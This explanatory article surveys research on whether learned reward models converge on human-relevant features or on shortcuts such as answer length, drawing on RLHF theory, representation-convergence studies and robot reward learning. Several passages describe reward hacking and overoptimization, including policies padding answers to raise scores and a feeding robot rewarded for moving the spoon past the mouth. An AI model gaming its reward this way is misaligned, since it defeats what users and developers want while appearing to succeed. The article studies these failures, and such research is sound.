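# Decisive experiments on whether learned rewards converge on human-relevant features

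## What a learned reward is and what convergence would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a number, the reward, for what it does and adjusting the system to increase that number. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward when the goal is a helpful answer or a robot's careful handling of a spoon, so developers learn it from people. They show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a model to the choices. This reward model then scores new responses, and the developers train a second system, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have used it on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

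A reward model can predict people's choices well by relying on the wrong property. If the better answers in the training data also tended to be longer, a model that scores only length will predict most of the choices correctly, but it will also score padded answers highly. Correctness here is a human-relevant feature, meaning something people want the reward to depend on. Length is a shortcut (much of the literature says "spurious feature"), which predicts the labels but is not what people want rewarded. Researchers disagree about whether reward models rely less on shortcuts as they grow and get more pretraining, the earlier stage in which a network learns to predict large amounts of text. In this dispute, convergence means that larger and better-pretrained models end up with rewards that depend on the human-relevant features and not on the shortcuts.

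### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B follows from the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The items need not be texts. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply the formula to the movements of simulated robots by summing the reward over every step.

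Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Each preference pair consists of two responses and a label for the winner, and its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

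The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The score of a single response therefore means nothing by itself, and the data constrain the reward only along the contrasts that the pairs contain. For example, if no pair compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, the loss does not determine which should score higher.

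The formula also makes assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who judged it. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. If two groups of annotators want different things, the formula will give each response one score that compromises between them.

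### Who picks the features

The formula leaves open what r looks like. In the older approach a designer lists the features, and the reward is their weighted sum,

r(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + …,

where each φ measures one property of the response y and training sets only the weights w. *APRIL* (2018), a system that learns to summarise from comparisons, fits a Bradley-Terry model of this kind. Anyone can look at the weights and see what counts. The price is that the reward cannot depend on anything the designer left off the list.

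In current practice, a network learns the features. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds a small layer (a "head") that turns the network's final internal state into one number, and trains the result on the loss above. The head usually computes a weighted sum too, but its inputs are the network's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text), and no designer chose what those represent.

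*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than a hundred robotics papers with this choice in mind and proposes a formal measure of how closely a robot's representation matches a person's. Its running example is a robot carrying a mug of coffee, which should take into account efficiency, the angle of the mug and its distance from the owner's belongings. A designer can't expect to list every feature that matters. A network can learn without such a list, but it tends to pick up correlations that hold only in the training data, and it can behave arbitrarily badly once conditions change. Both approaches take effort, either from the designer to build the features or from the data collector to gather examples varied enough to break the false correlations.

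If we can list the human-relevant features and the shortcuts, we can split the score difference between two responses into a part from each. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance on shortcuts as the average square of the shortcut part. The paper studies direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and derives an implicit reward from the policy's own probabilities, but the measure also applies to separate reward models. For a neural network, we have no such list, so the paper instead measures the score gap between responses that differ only in the shortcut and have equal merit. Any such gap is reliance on the shortcut, whatever happens inside the network. These pairs are hard to make by editing, because a rewrite that lengthens an answer may also make it clearer, and the gap would then partly reflect merit.

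### Represented, used, acted on

Saying that a reward model "has learned" what people care about may mean that the network represents the human-relevant feature, so that a signal in its activations tracks, say, correctness. It may also mean that the reward depends on the feature, so that changing only correctness changes the score. The strongest reading is that a policy trained on the reward does what people want. These claims are easy to conflate, but each can be true while the next is false.

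A network can represent a feature that its output hardly uses. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined image classifiers that relied on the background of a picture instead of the object in it, and did badly when the two didn't match. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which backgrounds no longer matched objects, made the classifiers much more robust. The network already represented the object features, but its last layer gave them too little weight. These were classifiers, but a reward model's head sits on its network in the same way.

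This is why interpretability researchers distinguish weaker and stronger senses in which a model "represents" a feature. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on the model's activations) can extract a signal correlated with it on familiar data. It calls the feature steerable only if editing that signal changes what the model does. Many decodable features may not be steerable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with the features that most affect a language model's true-or-false answers when altered, and its results suggest that many of the probe's features have little effect on the answers.

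A reward can also depend on the right feature and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.2 points for every additional hundred words. In the training pairs, the two answers never differ by more than 300 words, so length adds at most 0.6 points and correctness decides every comparison. The model's accuracy is perfect, and its reward does depend on correctness. But a policy trained on this reward can write much longer answers. On a question it cannot solve, it gets 2.2 points for 1,100 words of padding, more than it would for a short correct answer. Tien and colleagues found a version of this problem in a simulated feeding robot, whose reward kept rising as the spoon went past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

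Not every error in a reward does such damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting the best-scoring one does no harm. An error matters when it falls on behaviour that optimisation favours, as the bonus for length does. The usual symptom is overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Gao and colleagues in 2023 used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

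Good behaviour also does not prove that the reward is good. Under a reward that scores only length, a policy will look fine as long as it stays in situations where length and correctness go together.

### Human-relevant in which sense

Annotators tend to favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the evidence. For example, Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that length and preference correlate in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons, and Li and colleagues found in 2024 that controlling for length substantially reorders model rankings based on crowdsourced votes. Does this make length a human-relevant feature?

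If "human-relevant features" means whatever drives the labels, then length is one. Annotators responded to length, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher has captured something real about them. On this reading, convergence is close to trivial, since it amounts to predicting the labels well.

If "human-relevant" means what people would endorse on reflection, length mostly doesn't qualify. Few annotators, if asked, would say that an answer should win because it is longer. What people choose can differ from what they would endorse, even among experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed blinded comparisons of clinical answers and found that surface characteristics explained a slightly larger share of the variation in clinicians' votes than safety-critical differences did, though it describes this split as descriptive. The clinicians probably would not defend that weighting.

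People do not always reach one answer by reflecting, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Some annotators have no settled view and make one up when asked. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that clear differences in quality probably do rest on stable preferences, and see the problem as lying with contested, value-laden questions.

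What a designer specified can differ from both. *One Bias After Another* (2026) specifies that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer over a right one. Reward may still be related to length overall. An experimenter can test whether a learned reward meets this target, but the target is one team's decision, and users who like thorough explanations might reasonably have chosen differently.

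Even careful work can mix up these senses of "preferences". In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) assume that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. They also say that spurious features can come from annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses at equal quality. Both statements hold only if "preferences" means considered preferences in the assumption and labels in the example. The dispute over convergence is most interesting for considered preferences, because a model could fit its labels perfectly and still fail to learn them. Experiments usually replace considered preferences with a true reward that the experimenter writes down, which makes the answer checkable but means the experimenter stipulates what people want.

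### A worked example

Suppose annotators compare a right answer and a wrong answer to each of a set of questions. Correctness is the causal feature, meaning it determines which answer people want. Length is the shortcut, and the right answer is longer in 95% of pairs. The other 5% are conflict pairs, in which the wrong answer is longer. Annotators choose the right answer 90% of the time, and their errors are random and unrelated to length. One reward scores answers only by correctness, and another scores them only by length.

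| Kind of pair | Share of all pairs | Correctness-only reward matches the label | Length-only reward matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree, label right | 85.5% | yes | yes |
| Features agree, label flipped | 9.5% | no | no |
| Conflict, label right | 4.5% | yes | no |
| Conflict, label flipped | 0.5% | no | yes |

On held-out pairs of the same kind, the correctness reward scores 85.5 + 4.5 = 90% and the length reward scores 85.5 + 0.5 = 86%. The gap is only four points, but on the conflict pairs alone, with their labels corrected, the correctness reward scores 100% and the length reward scores 0%.

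If the features agree on a share a of pairs and annotators flip a share e of labels, the gap in held-out accuracy is (1 − a)(1 − 2e), here 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Noisier labels shrink the gap. If the features always agree (a = 1), the last two rows of the table disappear and the gap is zero. Both rewards then score 90%, and more pairs from the same source cannot distinguish them.

The Bradley-Terry loss behaves the same way. Suppose each feature adds its weight to the score difference if it favours response A and subtracts it if it favours B. When the two features agree on 95% of pairs and data is unlimited, the best fit puts a weight of 2.20 on correctness (the natural logarithm of 9, which reproduces the annotators' 90%) and exactly 0 on length. When they agree on 100% of pairs, every pair of weights that sums to 2.20 gives the same loss, whether the weight is all on correctness, all on length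 or split evenly. Which weights the network learns then depends on its starting point, how easily it computes each feature, and the details of training.

The weight of exactly 0 depends on some generous assumptions. Moya and colleagues analyze an approximation of the loss that holds when score differences are small. They prove that, except in special cases, training leaves some weight on the shortcut even with unlimited data if the shortcut predicts the winner on average or correlates with the causal features. Both conditions hold here, but their effects happen to cancel because the annotators' errors are unrelated to length.

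The example also assumes that the learner can measure correctness perfectly, although correctness is much harder to compute than length. Suppose the network's internal signal for correctness is right on only 90% of pairs, with errors independent of everything else. The best-fitting reward then puts weight on both signals but follows length whenever they disagree, so it scores 0% on the conflict pairs. At 95% accuracy, the correctness signal becomes as reliable as length. A small improvement beyond that point makes the best-fitting reward follow correctness instead and get about 95% of the conflict pairs right.

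Assuming that annotators err at random is also generous. If they pick the longer answer on 60% of conflict pairs, the length reward scores 88.5% on held-out data and the correctness reward 87.5%, so the wrong reward scores higher. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language companion to the theorem, describes a more general version of the problem, in which every response has an "actually good" score and a correlated "looks good" score. Length is easy to measure, but there is no comparably simple measure of how good a response looks.

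### The dispute

Some researchers expect scale and pretraining to make learned rewards converge on human-relevant features. They argue that a large network pretrained on human writing already represents correctness and honesty accurately before reward training begins, and that the loss will put weight on whichever signal best explains people's choices. Others respond that the network represents the correlates of those qualities equally well, including what an annotator is likely to approve of. If a correlate always agrees with the intended feature in training, or if annotators err in the correlate's favour, extra capacity does not make the fit select the intended feature. The open questions are how often real preference data fail to separate the two, and which one large pretrained networks learn when that happens.

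## The case that scale and pretraining are enough

Optimists argue that large networks represent the world in similar ways and that the concepts they share are roughly the ones people use. Reward training would then only have to pick out the right concepts, which would take few labels. Much of the evidence comes from vision and language models that predict or classify, rather than from reward models.

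### Why large networks might represent the world alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as networks are trained only on images and text. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the paper began in early 2023, when researchers could see that scaling improved models but didn't know why.

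A representation here is the vector (list of numbers) that a network computes for an input. Different networks use different axes, so Huh and colleagues compare similarity structures, meaning which inputs each network places close together. They give three reasons to expect these structures to converge.

One argument for convergence is that each added task rules out some of the representations a network could use. A network that only has to separate photos of cats from photos of dogs can rely on the sofa in the background if the cats in its data are mostly indoors. A network that must also name the room, count the animals and caption the scene cannot treat cats and sofas as the same thing. Fewer representations are therefore available to general models, and predicting internet text amounts to a very large number of tasks.

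Greater capacity is another reason to expect larger networks to converge. If a best representation exists, two large networks can both reach it, whereas two small ones may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations.

Greater capacity could also lead to more varied solutions, since a billion-parameter network can fit the same data in many ways. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks favour simple fits, even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

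The simplicity argument supports the optimists only when many tasks constrain the network. Length is much simpler to compute than correctness, so when a network only has to fit preference labels, the bias towards simplicity favours length. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that shortcuts may exist for any special purpose. A reward model falls between the two, because developers take a broadly pretrained network and fit it to one narrow task. One of their results suggests that the narrow step can matter. CLIP, an image model that learns from captions, matched language models more closely than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on image classification.

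### The endpoint for contrastive learners

For one family of learners, Huh and colleagues derive the endpoint mathematically. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from those that a random draw put together. It gives each observation a vector and treats a large dot product between two vectors as evidence that the observations belong together. With enough data, and in a smooth enough world, the best solution satisfies

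f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If boats appear near harbours eight times as often as chance would give, it equals log 8, about 2.1.

If every event in the world produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, the boat and harbour photographs occur together as often as the boat and harbour sentences do. The right-hand side is then the same for images and text apart from the constant, so an image learner and a text learner reach the same similarity structure without seeing each other's data.

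Real observations do not map one-to-one onto the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that models will align only as far as their inputs share information. Rewards raise a further problem, because the representation that models converge on captures which things tend to occur together. If thorough answers tend to be long, a perfect learner will pick up that association, but the statistics don't show whether people value thoroughness or length. That information has to come from labels or instructions.

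### How much agreement the measurements show

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They found the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to each image and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, for the best-matching pair of layers. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on any one pair of layers. Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the language model's skill at predicting text and reached 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more of 19 test tasks agreed more with one another.

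Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size alone inflates many such similarity scores. Wider networks have longer vectors, and with only 1,024 samples, long unrelated vectors look similar by chance. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair scores higher by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that images no longer matched them, recomputed the best score many times, and counted as agreement only what exceeded the shuffled results. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear centered kernel alignment, a measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once, and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge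 on which inputs are near each other, but not on a shared global geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this draws the line between what converges and what doesn't in the wrong place. The paper uses a global measure that also ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items in each model, then counts the links that the two models share. After the same correction, this agreement also grew with model size, but it weakened when the models had to agree on distances too. Under a rule that cuts a shared link's weight to about 0.39 for a 10% mismatch in distance, only 35% to 39% of the agreement remained, and stricter rules progressively flattened the trend with size. This is awkward for the mathematical argument because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, convergence in the idealised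 world implies that distances agree as well.

The most damaging result comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which enlarged the collection of images from 1,024 to 15 million. Agreement between one vision model and one language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable. With only 1,024 images, a picture of a car may have no close match, so both models pick any other vehicle and appear to agree. With 15 million, the vision model might retrieve a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held up when the neighbourhood grew to 1% of the collection, so the models do share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement rises with language-model strength but levels off for recent models.

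A reward model has to distinguish between answers within the same broad category, such as two answers to the same chemistry question, based on fine differences. The measurements provide little evidence about whether large models agree at that level of detail, or whether they would agree on other material. A representation depends on the test data as well as the model, so *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers it unlikely that models and their capacity alone can explain alignment.

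Tests of whether one network can use another's representations give the hypothesis somewhat better support. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict how an environment will change, and used a simple mapping to connect the internal representations of one to those of another. Several pairs of high-quality models kept their planning performance, although architecture limited the effect. Networks that can use each other's representations share more than which inputs they treat as similar.

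### Whether the shared concepts are human ones

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is the main argument that models will share concepts with people and not only with each other. To predict what a thrown ball will do to a window, we need its mass, speed and direction and almost nothing about its atoms. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most of the world works like this, so a short summary of a system can hold the information that is relevant far away from it. On this view, these summaries are the objects and categories that people think in, and a wide range of other learners will find them too. People care about trees and other people rather than patterns of pixels, so these concepts are also the "inputs to human values". If the hypothesis is right, a large model will already have the concepts that a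 reward should use. Slides on the Topos Institute site add that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

The step from physical objects to values is the weak one. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's agenda, questions both the agenda's relevance to alignment and its progress. In a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a reader objects that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. "An answer that evaluators will approve of" is also a good summary in Wentworth's sense, because it is short and predicts a great deal, such as votes and sales. A model that learns natural concepts should therefore learn that one alongside correctness.

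*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from philosophy, the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a horse is present, and also when a cow is present on a dark night. Correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents horses or horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Measures of similarity between models rely on such correlations, so the hypothesis "risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation". Two reward models could match perfectly because both track answers that look correct. This is more likely because today's large models learn from much the same photographs, text and code.

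Comparisons with people are better evidence than comparisons between models, and the results for colour are encouraging. Earlier work found that distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between colours, and that the resemblance increases with model size. Huh and colleagues reproduced the resemblance and recovered roughly the same layout by analysing which pixel colours occur near each other in photographs.

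The evidence is weaker for how people judge objects. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared models with people on 1.46 million judgements in which a person saw three images and picked the odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no model can exceed about 67%. A model's accuracy at classifying images barely predicted its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099), and size and architecture had essentially no effect. The training data and objective mattered much more. Models trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied image collections, matched people substantially better.

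Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a linear transformation, which stretches and recombines the entries of each vector, to the human choices. Agreement improved substantially on images not used in the fit, and on two other data sets where people had arranged images on a screen by similarity. The vectors therefore already contained much of what people respond to, but with the wrong weight. If scale and pretraining are enough, the same pattern should appear in reward training. But the models date from 2022 or before, and judging whether a spoon resembles a ladle is very different from judging an answer. The fit also used a very large set of judgements, and *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used an even larger one, 4.70 million from 12,340 people. Neither study shows whether a few labels would have been enough.

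### Why a few labels might suffice

The argument that a few labels are enough is that they only need to select a concept the pretrained network has already learned. Suppose the network represents a million features, each of which favours one response in any pair, and people's labels follow exactly one of them, correctness. An unrelated feature has a 50% chance of matching each label. After 30 labels, the chance that even one unrelated feature has matched them all is about one in a thousand. Thirty labels can therefore identify correctness among the million features, though they would be far too few to teach a network the concept from scratch.

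Features that are correlated with the right one take more labels to rule out. A shortcut that agrees with correctness on 95% of pairs has about a 1% chance of matching all of 90 labels. If it agrees on 99.9% of pairs, it takes about 4,600 labels to bring that chance down to 1%, and if it always agrees, no number of labels will rule it out. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how often the closest correlate disagrees with the intended feature. A larger model may represent the intended feature more accurately, but it can't change how often the two disagree in the data.

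Annotators' errors make this worse. If annotators favour the shortcut often enough on conflict pairs, as in the earlier worked example, collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the shortcut. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately. If so, a large reward model would converge on its annotators' preferences, including their taste for long answers.

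One response is to use fewer labels and rely more on pretraining. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, recommend replacing large-scale fine-tuning with setups that give the model a few examples or none. They describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out items that a model solves easily, and larger models then find subtler correlations. Scores on HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%. They don't think better filtering can end this cycle. Their advice supports relying on pretraining, but they also describe stronger models exploiting more shortcuts when trained on large labelled sets, which weakens the case that scale is enough.

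### Reward models that reason before scoring

The recent version of the optimistic case adds computation when the reward model judges a response. In 2025 and 2026, developers built reward models that write out an analysis, for example by reworking a calculation or checking each claim against the question, before giving a score or verdict.

Detecting length takes a single pass, while establishing correctness often takes several steps, so an ordinary reward model may follow length because its signal for correctness is poor. In the worked example, if reasoning raised the accuracy of that signal from 90% to 97%, the best-fitting reward would switch from length to correctness with no change to the labels. Reasoning also lets developers state what they want in words. For example, an instruction to ignore length gives a model that understands it information that the preference pairs may not contain.

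This is a good reply to the claim that correctness is too hard to compute, but it doesn't help with misleading labels. If training rewards the model for matching annotators who favour long answers, the model can learn to write reasoning that finds merits in long answers. The score may also not depend on the written analysis, so a model could check the arithmetic correctly and still prefer the longer response. Higher accuracy on ordinary preference pairs would not rule out these problems, as the worked example showed. A more direct test uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ in only one feature, and compares the score gap with and without the written reasoning.

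### What the view predicts

Huh and colleagues mention similarity to the brain only briefly, as further support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead derives predictions about brain similarity from convergence. If models and brains both approach one representation of reality, then larger models, more broadly trained models and models that handle both images and text should each match brain recordings better. The optimistic view of rewards implies similar predictions. Reliance here is relative to the reward's response to the human-relevant feature.

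- With the preference data held fixed, reliance on the shortcut falls as the pretrained model grows. If it stays flat or rises over a wide range of sizes, scale is not doing the work.

- At a fixed size, broader pretraining lowers reliance. A network that starts from random weights should do much worse than a pretrained one on the same pairs. If the two rely on the shortcut equally, pretraining has not supplied the advantage that the argument needs.

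- Larger models need fewer conflict pairs to reach the same low reliance. Finding that a large model needs as many as a small one would count against the claim that reward training only selects among existing concepts.

- Independently pretrained large reward models agree with each other on conflict pairs, and also with people's considered judgements. High agreement between models combined with low agreement with people would mean convergence on the wrong thing.

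- Reasoning before scoring lowers reliance when the labels stay the same. A reasoning model whose score still rises with padding, even when its written analysis correctly finds no added merit, would contradict this.

The strongest version of the view, that scale and pretraining are enough without qualification, also predicts that large models will rely on the human-relevant feature even when it agrees with the shortcut on every pair in the data, so that the labels favour neither. A large model that relied on the shortcut in this case would refute that version. A more cautious optimist can hold that some conflict pairs, in which the two features disagree, are always necessary. This position is easier to defend, but it should specify how many conflict pairs a model of a given size needs, because otherwise any failed experiment can be blamed on having too few.

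## The case that scale and pretraining are not enough

Researchers who doubt that scale and pretraining are enough explain bad rewards in two ways. According to the missing-feature view, the network lacks the feature that people judge by, or has only a distorted version of it. Someone then has to teach the feature, and more comparisons of the usual kind may never do so. According to the underdetermination view, the network has the feature, but a reward that depends on a shortcut fits the labels just as well. In that case, comparisons that separate the feature from the shortcut should be enough.

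### One task, two representations

The missing-feature view is most developed in robotics, where a person and a machine perceive the same scene differently. In the review *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues describe a person and a robot in the same situation. The person receives observations o_H through sight and hearing, and the robot receives observations o_R, such as camera images and joint angles. They turn these into representations φ_H(o_H) and φ_R(o_R). The person judges behaviour with a reward r_H(φ_H(o_H)), and the robot fits a reward r_θ(φ_R(o_R)) to those judgements. The robot therefore treats the person's judgements as though they depended on φ_R, when they actually depend on φ_H.

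Suppose a person cares about how close a mug of coffee comes to a laptop, but a robot's representation contains only the mug's angle and speed. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot can explain the push only in terms of angle and speed. It may conclude that the person likes slow movements.

Bobu and colleagues measure the alignment of two representations as

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min over F of Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

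The matrix F approximates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term is the total squared error of the best approximation over all situations. The second term penalizes the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, because spare dimensions can carry irrelevant features. The designer sets the strength of this penalty, λ. Limiting F to weighted sums is important because raw camera images contain nearly everything a person might care about, and a complicated enough function could extract it, but learning that function might take an impractical number of labels. A reward model's head usually computes a weighted sum too, so it could use any feature that F can rebuild.

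The size penalty counts against large networks even if their rewards never use the spare dimensions. The measure also requires φ_H, which nobody can write down for a real person, so experimenters substitute features they chose themselves.

Bobu and colleagues think it is unreasonable to assume that the two representations will align on their own. But they contrast robotics with language and vision, where very large datasets have produced impressive performance across tasks. An optimist can therefore accept their argument for robots but deny that it applies to a model pretrained on a large share of human writing.

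A feature can also be present but badly learned. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) argues that robots should distinguish this from a missing feature, because a badly learned feature needs more data, while a missing one has to be taught. The paper also describes "feature confusion", in which the representation lacks the feature but can still explain the person's input. An expressive network can usually find some combination of irrelevant inputs that accounts for a few corrections. Only a broad range of further input from the person will expose the problem, because eventually no single combination can explain all of it.

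### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

If a learned reward is missing features, teaching those features directly should improve it more than adding examples of the task. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) tested this on a seven-joint robot arm in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*.

Their robot begins with a few known features and a weight for each. When a person corrects its movement, it estimates how well those features can explain the correction, using the model

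P(τ) ∝ exp(β · R(τ)),

where τ is the corrected movement, R is its reward under the current features, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that reward. If no weighting of the known features makes the correction look sensible, the estimate of β drops towards zero. Below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it something new.

The person teaches a feature with a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, they hold the robot's arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily along the way, so each position should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 39 positions therefore gives 741 comparisons. The robot fits a small network to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature's value in place of the reward.

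In each of three tasks, the true reward depended equally on one feature the robot knew and one it did not. The unknown feature was distance from the laptop, the table or a person. The robot also knew whether the cup was upright, but this feature had zero weight, to test whether the methods would ignore it. The comparison method, deep inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. Its network received the known features and 27 numbers describing the positions of the arm's joints and the objects. Each demonstration contained 61 positions on average, compared with 39 for each trace.

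The researchers measured each learned reward's error against the true reward at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from the training data. Rewards built on taught features had lower error at every amount of data, and their error fell as the number of traces grew, while the error from demonstrations showed no such trend. Twelve volunteers then taught the same features to a simulated arm. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and rewards built on them still beat rewards from expert demonstrations. But all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can notice for themselves what a robot is missing.

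*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the journal version, applies the method before any task begins. A person first teaches each feature separately, then teaches how to combine them.

This is good evidence that teaching features works, but weaker evidence that the features were missing. The 27 numbers contained the positions of the arm and the laptop, so the demonstration network could have computed the distance between them. It may have failed because many rewards fit ten demonstrations, an ambiguity Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues describe. The networks were also tiny and started from random weights, so the experiment did not test pretraining.

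Teaching a feature directly did not remove shortcuts either. The researchers found it hard to train on positions and orientations together because the two were correlated, so they gave each network only one of them, in effect removing the shortcut by hand. In their review, Bobu and colleagues also report that taught feature sets had about a third of the alignment error of raw input, but noisy feature sets lost this advantage.

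### Aligning what a robot sees

A robot that works from camera images has no list of object positions, so its features have to come from a vision network. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, used preferences to adjust such a network instead of using them to train a reward. In their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), a person ranks three videos of a robot, and the network's representation is adjusted so that the best video lies closer to the second-best than to the worst. The reward for new behaviour is then how closely its frames match those of an expert video in the adjusted representation.

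In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. A simulated person with a known reward ranked 150 sets of three videos. Tian, Xu and colleagues gave every policy the true positions of the objects, so only the reward differed between methods. Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as policies trained on the true reward. No alternative succeeded much more than 10% of the time. Across 100 videos, RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the true reward, compared with 0.38 for a reward model trained directly on the same rankings. RAPL's video-matching method scored −0.09 when it used an unadjusted vision network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

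This result fits the underdetermination view better than the missing-feature view, even though the pretrained vision networks did not capture what the person cared about. RAPL started from the same ImageNet network and trained only a new final layer, which recombines the outputs of the layers below, so those layers must already have held the information needed to recognise grouping. The unadjusted network failed because it gave that information too little weight, much like the image classifiers that improved when researchers retrained only their last layer.

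The direct reward model also started from this network and trained only its last layer. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, an extended version of the work, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked at which parts of the image the model relied on. With 150 rankings, it relied on irrelevant areas such as the robot's arm and the background. With 300, it shifted slightly towards the objects, and its policies improved a little. The additional labels seem to have ruled out some of the wrong rewards. The comparison with RAPL isn't entirely fair, because RAPL's reward uses ten expert videos that the direct model does not.

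RAPL needed few labels. Its success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Tian, Wu and colleagues also aligned a physical robot on three tasks with 20 rankings from a real person, which they describe as a fifth of the usual human data. These results support the optimists' claim that a few labels can select an existing feature, provided that the labels are used to align the representation.

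### Writing the features down

Language lets a person name a feature instead of demonstrating it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three ways a robot's feature list can be wrong. It can leave out a relevant feature, include an irrelevant one, or describe a feature at the wrong level of abstraction. In the third case, the person and the robot categorize the world differently. For example, a robot may track distance from a laptop when its owner cares about distance from anything that a spill would ruin.

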